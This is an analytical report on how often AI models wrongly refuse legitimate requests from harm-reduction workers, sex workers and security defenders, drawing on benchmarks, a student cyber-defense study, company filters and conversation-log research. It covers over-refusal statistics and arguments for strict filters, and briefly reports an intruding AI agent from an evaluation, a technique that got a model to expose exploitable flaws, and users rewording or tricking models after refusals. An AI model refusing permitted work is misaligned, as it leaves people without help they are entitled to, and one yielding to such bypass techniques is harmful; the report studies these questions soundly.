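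Even people who support harm reduction disagree about how far chatbots should go. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that such tools need human supervision, because an error can be fatal and AI can't feel responsible for it. Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, avoids questions about buying or making drugs and directs people to human services if they mention signs of overdose risk, wounds or injecting for the first time. If outreach workers can rely on a tool like this, a refusal from a general chatbot burdens them less.

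### When a refusal about sex counts as safe

Some widely used tests could reward a model for refusing questions about sex. SORRY-Bench contains 440 requests in 44 potentially unsafe categories, and a model counts as safer if it complies with fewer requests. One category, "Advice on Adult Content", covers sex advice, dating apps and access to pornography, all of which are legal for adults in most places.

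Xie and colleagues found that in 2024 Claude and Gemini models refused nearly all of the ten requests for adult advice, on the ground that discussing such personal topics was unethical. Earlier OpenAI models had also refused most of them, but GPT-4o answered most. The researchers connect this change to OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, which permitted discussion of adult topics. Each category accounts for 2.3% of the requests, so a model that went from refusing all the requests for adult advice to answering them all would appear 2.3 percentage points less safe.

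SORRY-Bench puts prostitution in its "Sexual Crimes" category, alongside rape, sexual assault and pornography. This was one of the three categories that models refused most, with average compliance of 9% to 11% across 56 models. The category has only ten requests, so the result can't show how models treat prostitution on its own. The grouping also doesn't account for places where selling sex is legal.

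Xie and colleagues call the categories in SORRY-Bench "potentially" unsafe and suggest that developers ignore any they consider acceptable. They also warn that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of over-refusal. A developer or customer who looks only at the total score may still treat a refusal to give dating advice as progress.

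### False refusals on sexual subjects

Over-refusal tests use prompts that models should answer, so a refusal counts as an error. One of the largest is *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including sexual content. The researchers had one language model write harmful prompts and turn them into harmless ones that sounded suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. The researchers also made a harder test from about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

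The table gives the percentage of these hard prompts that some older models refused.

| | Sexual prompts | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 48.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.1% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3% | 88.0% |

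These figures are out of date, but they show how much false refusals depended on the model. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused far fewer sexual prompts than their predecessors, while Google's newer models refused far more. Most of the models refused sexual prompts less often than they refused the test's prompts overall, so sex is not always the subject on which models are most cautious.

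The rates also don't estimate what an ordinary user experienced. The researchers chose the hard prompts because models refused them, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for typical questions. No sex worker or sexual-health worker wrote the prompts, and the "sexual" category could cover anything from contraception to erotica. Cui and colleagues also tried human workers as judges but found that many lacked the specialist knowledge the prompts required, which is a further reason to include judges from the occupation being studied.

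Cui and colleagues also included 600 harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). A low false refusal rate benefits a group only if the model still refuses dangerous requests. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had few false refusals but refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

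### Questions people expect a model to refuse

Test questions can't measure what people decide not to ask. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health. Fourteen were women and four were non-binary, and half of the 18 lived in states that ban abortion.

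Most participants found the chatbots useful, and 17 considered the information accurate, up to date and readable. But six worried that the answers might be biased or that chatbots might censor information in particular states, especially about abortion and birth control. One participant wondered whether ChatGPT was "not allowed to say certain things in different states." Some expected chatbots to refuse questions about abortion indirectly, by advising users to see a doctor.

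The study recorded these beliefs but did not measure refusals or check whether answers changed with the user's location. Researchers could test this by sending the same question from accounts in Texas and California. The interviews do show that people can lose help without being refused. Fifteen participants withheld personal details from chatbots, and one avoided asking about miscarriage. Six of the nine participants in states that ban abortion said they avoided asking chatbots about it because of the legal risk. A model that answered every abortion question correctly would still not help them. Sex workers may hold back for similar reasons, particularly where their work is illegal.

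### What a fair test for sex workers would ask

None of these tests measures how often models refuse requests that sex workers make in their work. SORRY-Bench mixes prostitution with violent crimes, OR-Bench reports results only for a broad sexual category, and the interviews are about health. A fair test would start from the tasks that sex work involves.

Research on sex workers' safety practices is a useful guide for writing test requests. For *It's stressful having all these phones*, McDonald, Barwulor and colleagues interviewed 29 sex workers in Germany and Switzerland, where the work is legal, and surveyed 65 people there and in the UK. The table lists possible test requests based on five common practices from the survey. It pairs each with a similar request from someone else, so that researchers can isolate the effect of the occupation.

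| Safety practice | Share of respondents | Request to test | Similar request from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a working name | 77% | Write a profile that keeps my legal name private | A novelist with a pen name |
| Giving a friend appointment details and checking in afterwards | 68% | Draft a check-in plan for tonight's appointment | A nurse who visits patients alone |
| Keeping separate accounts or devices | 66% | Stop an app from linking my work and private phones | A teacher who wants privacy from pupils |
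| Checking clients' reputations | 51% | Ask a new client for a reference | An estate agent who shows empty houses alone |
| Hiding their face or identifying features in photos | 46% | Remove location data from my work photos | Someone hiding from a stalker |

Most of these requests contain nothing sexual, but some could still resemble wrongdoing. A working name could look like fraud, and separate phones could look like an attempt to avoid police. One survey respondent who works legally wipes their phone before travelling because they fear some countries will ban them for being a sex worker. A request for help wiping the phone could easily appear to belong in SORRY-Bench's category for evading law enforcement.

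The test should also include subjects on which company policies are stricter or less clear, such as advertisements and explicit captions. Researchers would have to report these results separately, because a high score on privacy advice could otherwise hide a total ban on the writing a performer needs to earn a living.

The survey percentages can't serve as the task mix because they show how many people use each practice, not how often anyone would ask a chatbot about it. McDonald and colleagues also published their work in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Few respondents used specialised security tools: 14% used a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, and 8% used a password manager. This might make a chatbot's advice valuable, or it might mean that sex workers distrust such technology and would not ask. Researchers would have to ask sex workers, including those in places where the work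 is illegal.

Finally, the test needs harmful requests that resemble the legitimate ones. A trafficker might also want an advertisement, a false name or a schedule of appointments, but for a person under their control. A good model should refuse when the request makes that control clear, and still help someone who works independently. Without these harmful requests, a company could get a perfect score by removing its safeguards against trafficking.

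## Security requests recorded in a live defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American student contest. These requests are a record of what people ask while doing security work, which researchers who write their own test questions have to guess. In the contest, teams of students, known as blue teams, protect live computer systems while professionals attack them, so the students wrote their requests under time pressure, often during a break-in. Because all the students were taking part in an approved exercise, the researchers counted every refusal as a false refusal.

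The requests went to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each record consists of one request and one response. The researchers sorted the requests by model, by subject and by whether they contained certain words.

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
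| With a word associated with attacks | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, but this may not be a fair comparison. Campbell and colleagues do not say that every request went to every model. If all 2,390 requests had gone to all three models, there would be 7,170 responses, and a 12.2% refusal rate would mean about 875 refusals, but they report 291. Students may have divided their requests among the models, in which case Claude may have received riskier ones. Alternatively, about 797 requests may have gone to all three models, which would make the comparison fair but the dataset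 only a third as large as it appears.

Nor does a low rate make Llama the better model, because the dataset contains no requests from attackers.

### How the study counted refusals

Software counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases, such as apologies, statements of inability or warnings about misuse. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the resulting 12.2% as "outright refusal", but the paper's own definition also includes deflections and answers too general to use.

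The list of phrases includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a model might well write while correctly explaining a piece of malware. Counting such answers as refusals would inflate the refusal rates for malware analysis and for requests with attack-related words, which are among the highest in the study.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The software flagged 100 of these as refusals, while a majority of the three judged 70 to be refusals. The software and the majority agreed on 160 responses, which implies 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. The software flagged half of the checked sample but only 12% of the whole dataset, so the sample must have contained a disproportionate number of flagged responses. If the error rates for flagged and unflagged responses hold across the whole dataset, it contains about 102 false alarms and 105 missed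 refusals, and the overall refusal rate hardly changes. The check therefore doesn't support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their reported rates are upper bounds.

That estimate of missed refusals is rough because it depends on only five responses. The comparisons between subjects and between wordings are less reliable than the overall rate because they depend on the software correctly identifying which requests the models refused.

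### Words associated with attacks

The researchers searched the requests for 11 words, including "exploit" (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and "payload" (the part of an attack that does the damage). The models refused requests with these words 2.72 times as often as the rest. The researchers call the other requests "semantically equivalent" but didn't match them in pairs, so students who wrote "exploit" may have asked for riskier things.

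Requests containing the listed words were also rare. They can have made up only about 5% of all requests, or roughly 120, because the overall refusal rate is only one percentage point higher than the rate for requests without the words. The models refused about 36 of them, so around seven in eight refusals were of requests without any of these words. Even if the words caused the entire difference in refusal rates, they would explain only about 23 of the 291 refusals.

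Another part of the study supports this. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A program that used only the presence of a listed word or a statement of authorisation did little better, scoring 0.572. A program that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, scored 0.827.

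The refusals therefore depended much more on the whole request than on particular words. Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse whatever resembles harmful content, without considering intent. They may be right, but embeddings also capture real differences in risk, so a high score can't show whether the resemblance was superficial. The score may also be too high, because students on one team probably sent many similar requests, and Campbell and colleagues don't mention keeping these together when dividing the data into training and test sets.

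The figures by subject have similar weaknesses. Searches for terms such as "virus" and "harden" determined each request's subject, so a question about installing antivirus software could count as malware analysis. The paper doesn't give the number of requests in each category, so the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could come from seven refusals in 16 requests. Hardening also involves little attack-related vocabulary, so vocabulary doesn't easily explain its high refusal rate.

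### Stating authorisation

Surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which students appeared to state that they had permission or were defenders, compared with 11.6% of the others. Again, the requests in the two groups were different. The software counted "blue team", "authorized", "our network" and "defender" as statements of authorisation, so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, could have ended up in the first group.

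The researchers then used a language model to remove the statements while keeping the technical task, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because it compares versions of the same request. But they describe rewriting requests that the models had already refused, and they didn't resend the originals as a control. The models probably wouldn't have refused all of them a second time. The rewrite also changed other wording in the one example the paper prints.

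The models refused 50.0% of requests that contained both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation, the highest refusal rate in the study. They refused 28.7% of requests that contained an attack-related word but no such statement. The reported rates imply that the first group had only about ten requests, of which the models refused five. If the true refusal rate were the same for both groups, five or more refusals out of ten would occur by chance about one time in eight.

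The general finding is still plausible, since Kucherenko and colleagues found a similar effect for lawyers. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of authorisation as a sign that someone is trying to bypass their safeguards. The size of the effect for security workers is still uncertain.

### A burden without a comparison group

The competition study shows that models can refuse security work, but not that they refuse it more often than other people's work. The researchers had no requests from accountants, nurses or even the same students doing other coursework. A refusal rate of 12.2% is probably far above what most users experience, but the study can't confirm this. Researchers could test it by recording requests from a timed accounting contest and sending those and the security requests to the same models.

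Some of the refusals may also have been correct. In the example the paper prints, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train people for a competition try-out. The purpose was legitimate, but the program would be just as useful to an intruder, and the student was not defending a system under attack.

The study didn't establish how much the refusals hurt teams' performance. Its methods section describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result. The comparison would have been useful, though a correlation could also have arisen because weaker teams asked different questions.

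### Filters on newer models

The three models in the study are now old, and companies have since added filters specifically for computer security. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. A filter sends suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, similarly sent requests blocked by its filter to Opus 4.8. A user may therefore receive an answer from a weaker model. A search for refusal phrases would miss these diversions, so auditors need to count them separately.

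After the release, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filter should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

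Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Anthropic's usage policy exempts this work, but the company chose to block it in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to trusted people. Blocking a penetration tester's request therefore counts as a false refusal under the usage policy, even though the filter worked as designed.

There are few figures for how often the filters make mistakes. Tech Jack Solutions reported early data from Anthropic showing that Fable 5's filter was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The burden could still be very uneven. If security workers accounted for 4% of sessions, a filter that interrupted every one of their sessions and nobody else's would still be under 5%. OpenAI expected its filter to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could also be concentrated in one group.

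Fable 5's rate probably rose after Anthropic released those data. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a stricter filter in *Redeploying Fable 5* and acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Reports from defenders

The best-documented case of a refusal hindering security work comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems and stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

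According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), Claude Opus and Fable were the models that largely refused. Anthropic listed both log analysis and incident response as benign, so these were false refusals by its own standard. TechTarget also reported a lab exercise at the security firm ExtraHop in which many models refused to look for signs of an attack on a known Windows flaw.

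Complaints about Fable 5 began the day after its release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who found that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the blogger's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. Fixing simple flaws was also on the benign list for Fable 5, though the blogger doesn't name the model.

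People outside security work can also trigger these filters. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports of OpenAI's filter flagging ordinary programming, including one about a user who was only reorganising interface code. If such mistakes are common, comparing security workers with other programmers would show a smaller disparity than comparing them with the general public.

None of these accounts gives a refusal rate, and people whose requests succeed have little reason to write about them. Some of the critics also sell security products. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates but doesn't publish any. The most balanced account is Antipov's (2026) Russian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*. An employee of a smartphone component maker told TechCrunch that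 the model stopped work as soon as it recognised a security task. Other researchers didn't find the filters a serious obstacle, because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and looked for flaws themselves.

Even verified access doesn't fully solve the problem. Antipov reports that approved users could send the same request on different days and receive a detailed answer, a shortened one or a refusal. This inconsistency burdens anyone planning work around the model, and an audit that sends each request only once would miss it.

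### The case for strict filters

The companies mainly argue that wrongly allowing a harmful request has become more dangerous. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The filter is a large part of what keeps users of Fable 5, the public version, from using those abilities. Under the threshold formula described earlier, greater harm from each misuse justifies refusing more requests that are probably harmless.

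Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin helps when somebody finds a small gap in the filter, because that gap is likely to expose only low-risk tasks. Anthropic also argues that without the filter, it could not have offered the model's other abilities to the public.

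A filter that looks too weak can harm defenders even more. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

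But that episode also supports the critics. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Blocking the technique therefore probably did little to hinder attackers, while the new filter interrupted ordinary programming more often.

A better filter might reduce this burden without giving attackers more help. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider a user's intent and authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the content of the request instead, because attackers can disguise their intentions. The framework weighs how much an answer would contribute to an attack, and how dangerous that attack would be, against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate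 users make such requests. The request's technical complexity affects both sides of that comparison. This approach would suit a common task like log analysis, but it can't distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder who asks for the same thing.

### Whether attackers face fewer restrictions

Many defenders argue that filters mainly restrict people who follow the rules. Criminals can use open-weight models and remove their safety training, while employers often require security staff to use approved commercial products. Campbell and colleagues add that refusals could disrupt unsupervised defensive agents most, since a refusal may stop one partway through a job with nobody there to notice.

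The Hugging Face case shows that filters can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show that criminals had escaped the same filters. Hugging Face made this argument at the time, saying that no usage policy bound the attacker while safeguards blocked the defenders. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the intruder came from an evaluation of its own models. According to Cisco Talos, OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards for the test.

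The argument also depends on how good the unrestricted models are. Cisco Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap with commercial models in reasoning ability. If so, filters on commercial models do little to stop attackers, and defenders can switch to the alternatives too, so their burden is mostly the effort of switching. If commercial models are still much better, refusals hurt defenders more, but the filters also keep attackers from using the better models.

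Switching is much easier for some defenders than for others. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to run a large model itself. A hospital with one security analyst probably has neither, and is unlikely to have tested a replacement before an attack begins. Confidentiality is another reason to switch. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in Hugging Face's logs from leaving its systems, and the security firm Crowdfense told TechCrunch that it prefers local models for finding flaws because the material is confidential. Counting the defenders who have moved to open-weight models would therefore overstate the effect of refusals.

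## Conversation logs and repeated monitoring of deployed models

After a refusal, a person may reword the request, change the subject or leave. Conversation logs record which of these happens, so they can help estimate how much difficulty each refusal causes, which is the hardest term in the burden formula to measure. Test questions can't show this because nobody asking them needs the answers.

### A natural experiment in refusals

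A simple comparison of users who received refusals with users who received answers can mislead, because the two groups asked for different things. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examined risky requests to Koala-13b, an open chatbot from 2023. Users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the difference to 3 points. Most of the gap arose because people who make the riskiest requests tend to stop sooner whatever the model replies.

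A company could avoid this problem by making its model refuse at random, but it would then have to answer some requests that its policy forbids. Kireyev instead uses the randomness that models already have, which can lead a model to refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a story in which one character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once.

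Kireyev first used a language model to label the chatbot's first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not. Software then converted the user's first message into an embedding, which represents its meaning, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave the message a risk score. Kireyev kept only requests that scored above 0.01, where refusals tend to occur.

The next step is to compare similar requests and estimate how much the refusals changed the chance that a user sent another message. One version pairs each refused request with a nearly identical answered one and checks whether each user continued. The main version uses all the conversations. It estimates how likely the model was to refuse each request and how likely the user was to continue, and gives more weight to answered requests that resemble refused ones.

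This comparison is fair only if refusals were random among similar requests. A hidden difference, such as a writing style that the embedding doesn't capture, could affect both the model's reply and the user's persistence. Kireyev therefore calculates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to overturn each result. A score of 3 means that the result would remain statistically significant unless a hidden difference at least tripled the odds of refusal between matched requests.

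### How refusals affected 15 models' users

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. WildChat has two samples, one from general traffic and one that Kireyev selected for risky requests. Four of the models appear in two sets of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and set. The table shows the 13 with enough data for a precise estimate.

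| Model | Conversations | Change in chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
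| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama 13b, no safety training | LMSYS | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

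In seven combinations, refusals significantly reduced the chance of another message, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. For some models, these effects are large. When the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered a request, users sent another message about 36% to 41% of the time, so a drop of 13 points is roughly a third of that rate.

The other six combinations showed no clear effect. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini is narrow and close to zero, so refusals probably made little difference to whether its users continued, but the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that refusals could have driven users away or made them much more persistent.

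Some of the seven significant drops are better supported than others. Only four scored above 3 on the test for hidden differences. Two more of the 13 combinations did too, but they had no clear effect in the main analysis. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with refusal labels from a second classifier, six of the seven drops remained significant, though this check did not account for users who had several conversations.

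Kireyev also argues that how much a refusal burdens users depends on who they are, because GPT-4o's estimates differ between the two WildChat samples. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If Kireyev is right, the same refusal could burden outreach workers more than other users.

### What users do after a refusal

A user who keeps chatting after a refusal may be trying to get past it. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into answering. Only 6.5% of the messages that users sent after an answer used such pressure or trickery.

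With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the apparent rise in engagement seems to come from the same people trying repeatedly. After the model refused a request, 41% of users' next messages were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, often with the content it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the estimated effect fell from 8.2 points to 1.9.

This method would count an outreach worker who needs four attempts to get an answer about a drug interaction as a user who stayed. Stopping is also ambiguous, because someone may stop after getting a good answer, or stop after a refusal and ask again in a new conversation or with another tool.

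Kireyev's estimates also combine false refusals with correct ones. If a user gives up after a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, the policy has worked. The study also selects requests by their scores on OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks mainly for material such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, so questions about malware or naloxone may score too low to be included.

### Why the models are old

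The LMSYS conversations date from April to August 2023. The newest model in the study is GPT-4.1 mini, whose conversations end in July 2025. The method needs large collections of real conversations, which companies rarely release. Kireyev notes that users of these two services were often enthusiasts and testers, and the study included only conversations in English.

Strict models are also the hardest to study this way. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few similar requests with answers for Kireyev to estimate its effect precisely. Newer filters could make this worse by blocking certain requests every time, which would leave no answered copies to compare with the refused ones.

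A company could apply the method to its current models for about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. Kireyev required at least 500 refused conversations for each estimate. At the 12.2% refusal rate in the student security competition, a company would need about 4,100 requests from security workers to reach 500 refusals. A large company almost certainly has that many, but it would need to know which users work in security.

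### Sending the same prompts over time

Companies can change how a model handles a subject without announcing it, so a refusal rate measured in July may be out of date by September. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to detect such changes. They chose 421 topics, mostly from the research subjects of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They added 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics and used the same version of each throughout the study.

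About every two weeks, the system sent every article to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me". It also sent DeepSeek Chinese translations. Because the prompts never changed, a lasting change in refusals had to come from the model or the systems around it. Encyclopedia articles should rarely violate a usage policy, so most of the refusals were probably mistaken.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On the Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5, so the system detected a restriction that the researchers expected.

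### Israel and medication abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had not announced this change. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza, or testing a new policy on one model, since GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation tool showed no similar rise. The researchers had collected ten articles per topic and removed irrelevant ones, so the increase is at most four articles.

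In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion articles rose from zero to 20%. It began to refuse "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing reasons that included "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill that allows private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. Dai and colleagues point out the timing but say they can only speculate about the cause.

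A jump like this could also be chance. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the articles on some dates and repeated them on others. With 52 categories and several models, some category is likely to jump in any given month, and a matching news story is usually easy to find.

The researchers therefore sent some articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times, and the other 12 times it failed in less obvious ways to repeat the article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article before. If the model had always refused that article 75% of the time, the chance of even two earlier runs without a refusal would have been one in 16. This supports the conclusion that GPT-4.1 became stricter about abortion, but the researchers describe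 no reruns for GPT-5.

### What repeated monitoring can miss

Copying out an encyclopedia article is an unusual task, and a model may refuse it for reasons unrelated to the article's subject. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, though it repeated more than 380 articles that were longer than one it had refused as too long. From 15 August, the researchers shortened articles refused for length and sent them again, so earlier refusal rates are not strictly comparable with later ones.

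The refusal rates also leave out indirect refusals. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with parts removed, and DeepSeek replaced an article's text on Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. Some of the fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore reflect a shift to indirect refusals.

A similar system could monitor how models respond to questions from security, harm-reduction and sex work. Dai and colleagues paid $150 to $210 for each run of GPT-5, largely because Wikipedia articles are long. Sending 300 short questions 20 times each would probably use about a tenth as much text, and the repetition would help distinguish real changes from chance variation.

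Neither AI Watchman nor Kireyev's method shows who bears the burden of refusals. AI Watchman collects no data from users. WildChat identifies users only by a hashed IP address, LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't identify them at all, and neither dataset records occupations.

### What company usage data could add

Companies have many more conversations and sometimes let outside researchers study them indirectly. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to classify and cluster conversations. The researchers received the size and description of each cluster but not the conversations. They found friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, in 49.7% of conversations.

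A similar study could measure refusals by subject, but it would have to treat policy violations differently. Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policy, fewer than 5% of the total, before it shared the data. If its software wrongly flags an outreach worker's question as a violation, the same error could cause a refusal and remove the conversation from the study. The data also excluded Claude Code, where security workers may do much of their work. The labels would also need more checking, because Shao and colleagues refined each one on only ten conversations from another dataset.

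Usage studies generally classify the task rather than the person. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies that matched Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT conversations to a US government list of work tasks. Such a study might count a question about a drug interaction as a pharmacist's task even if an outreach worker asked it.

Linking conversations to occupations is technically possible. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports totals by occupation group for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its researchers never had direct access to the raw conversations. This method could cover a hospital's security analyst who uses an employer's account, but it is unlikely to include a volunteer at a needle exchange or an independent sex worker.

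Privacy rules can also keep small groups out of published results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. If one user in 10,000 were an outreach worker, a study with that rule would need about two million users to report on them. Lowering the threshold would make it easier to identify individuals.

### Suspensions and appeals

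Companies publish some enforcement figures, but these mostly concern accounts, not refusals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. The figure for the second half of 2024 was about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The higher percentage could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned accounts for different reasons.

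The totals are weak evidence about usage policies because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported country (Anthropic, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*). Anthropic doesn't break down the worldwide total by reason or occupation. The number of successful appeals is also a poor estimate of wrongful bans, since there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. A sex worker may not appeal because appealing would mean telling the company about their work.

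OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports but no worldwide totals for suspensions or appeals. The company's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act sort enforcement actions by type of violation and include complaints, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But they cover only the EU, and they count warnings as suspensions, so a high number of suspensions doesn't necessarily mean many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

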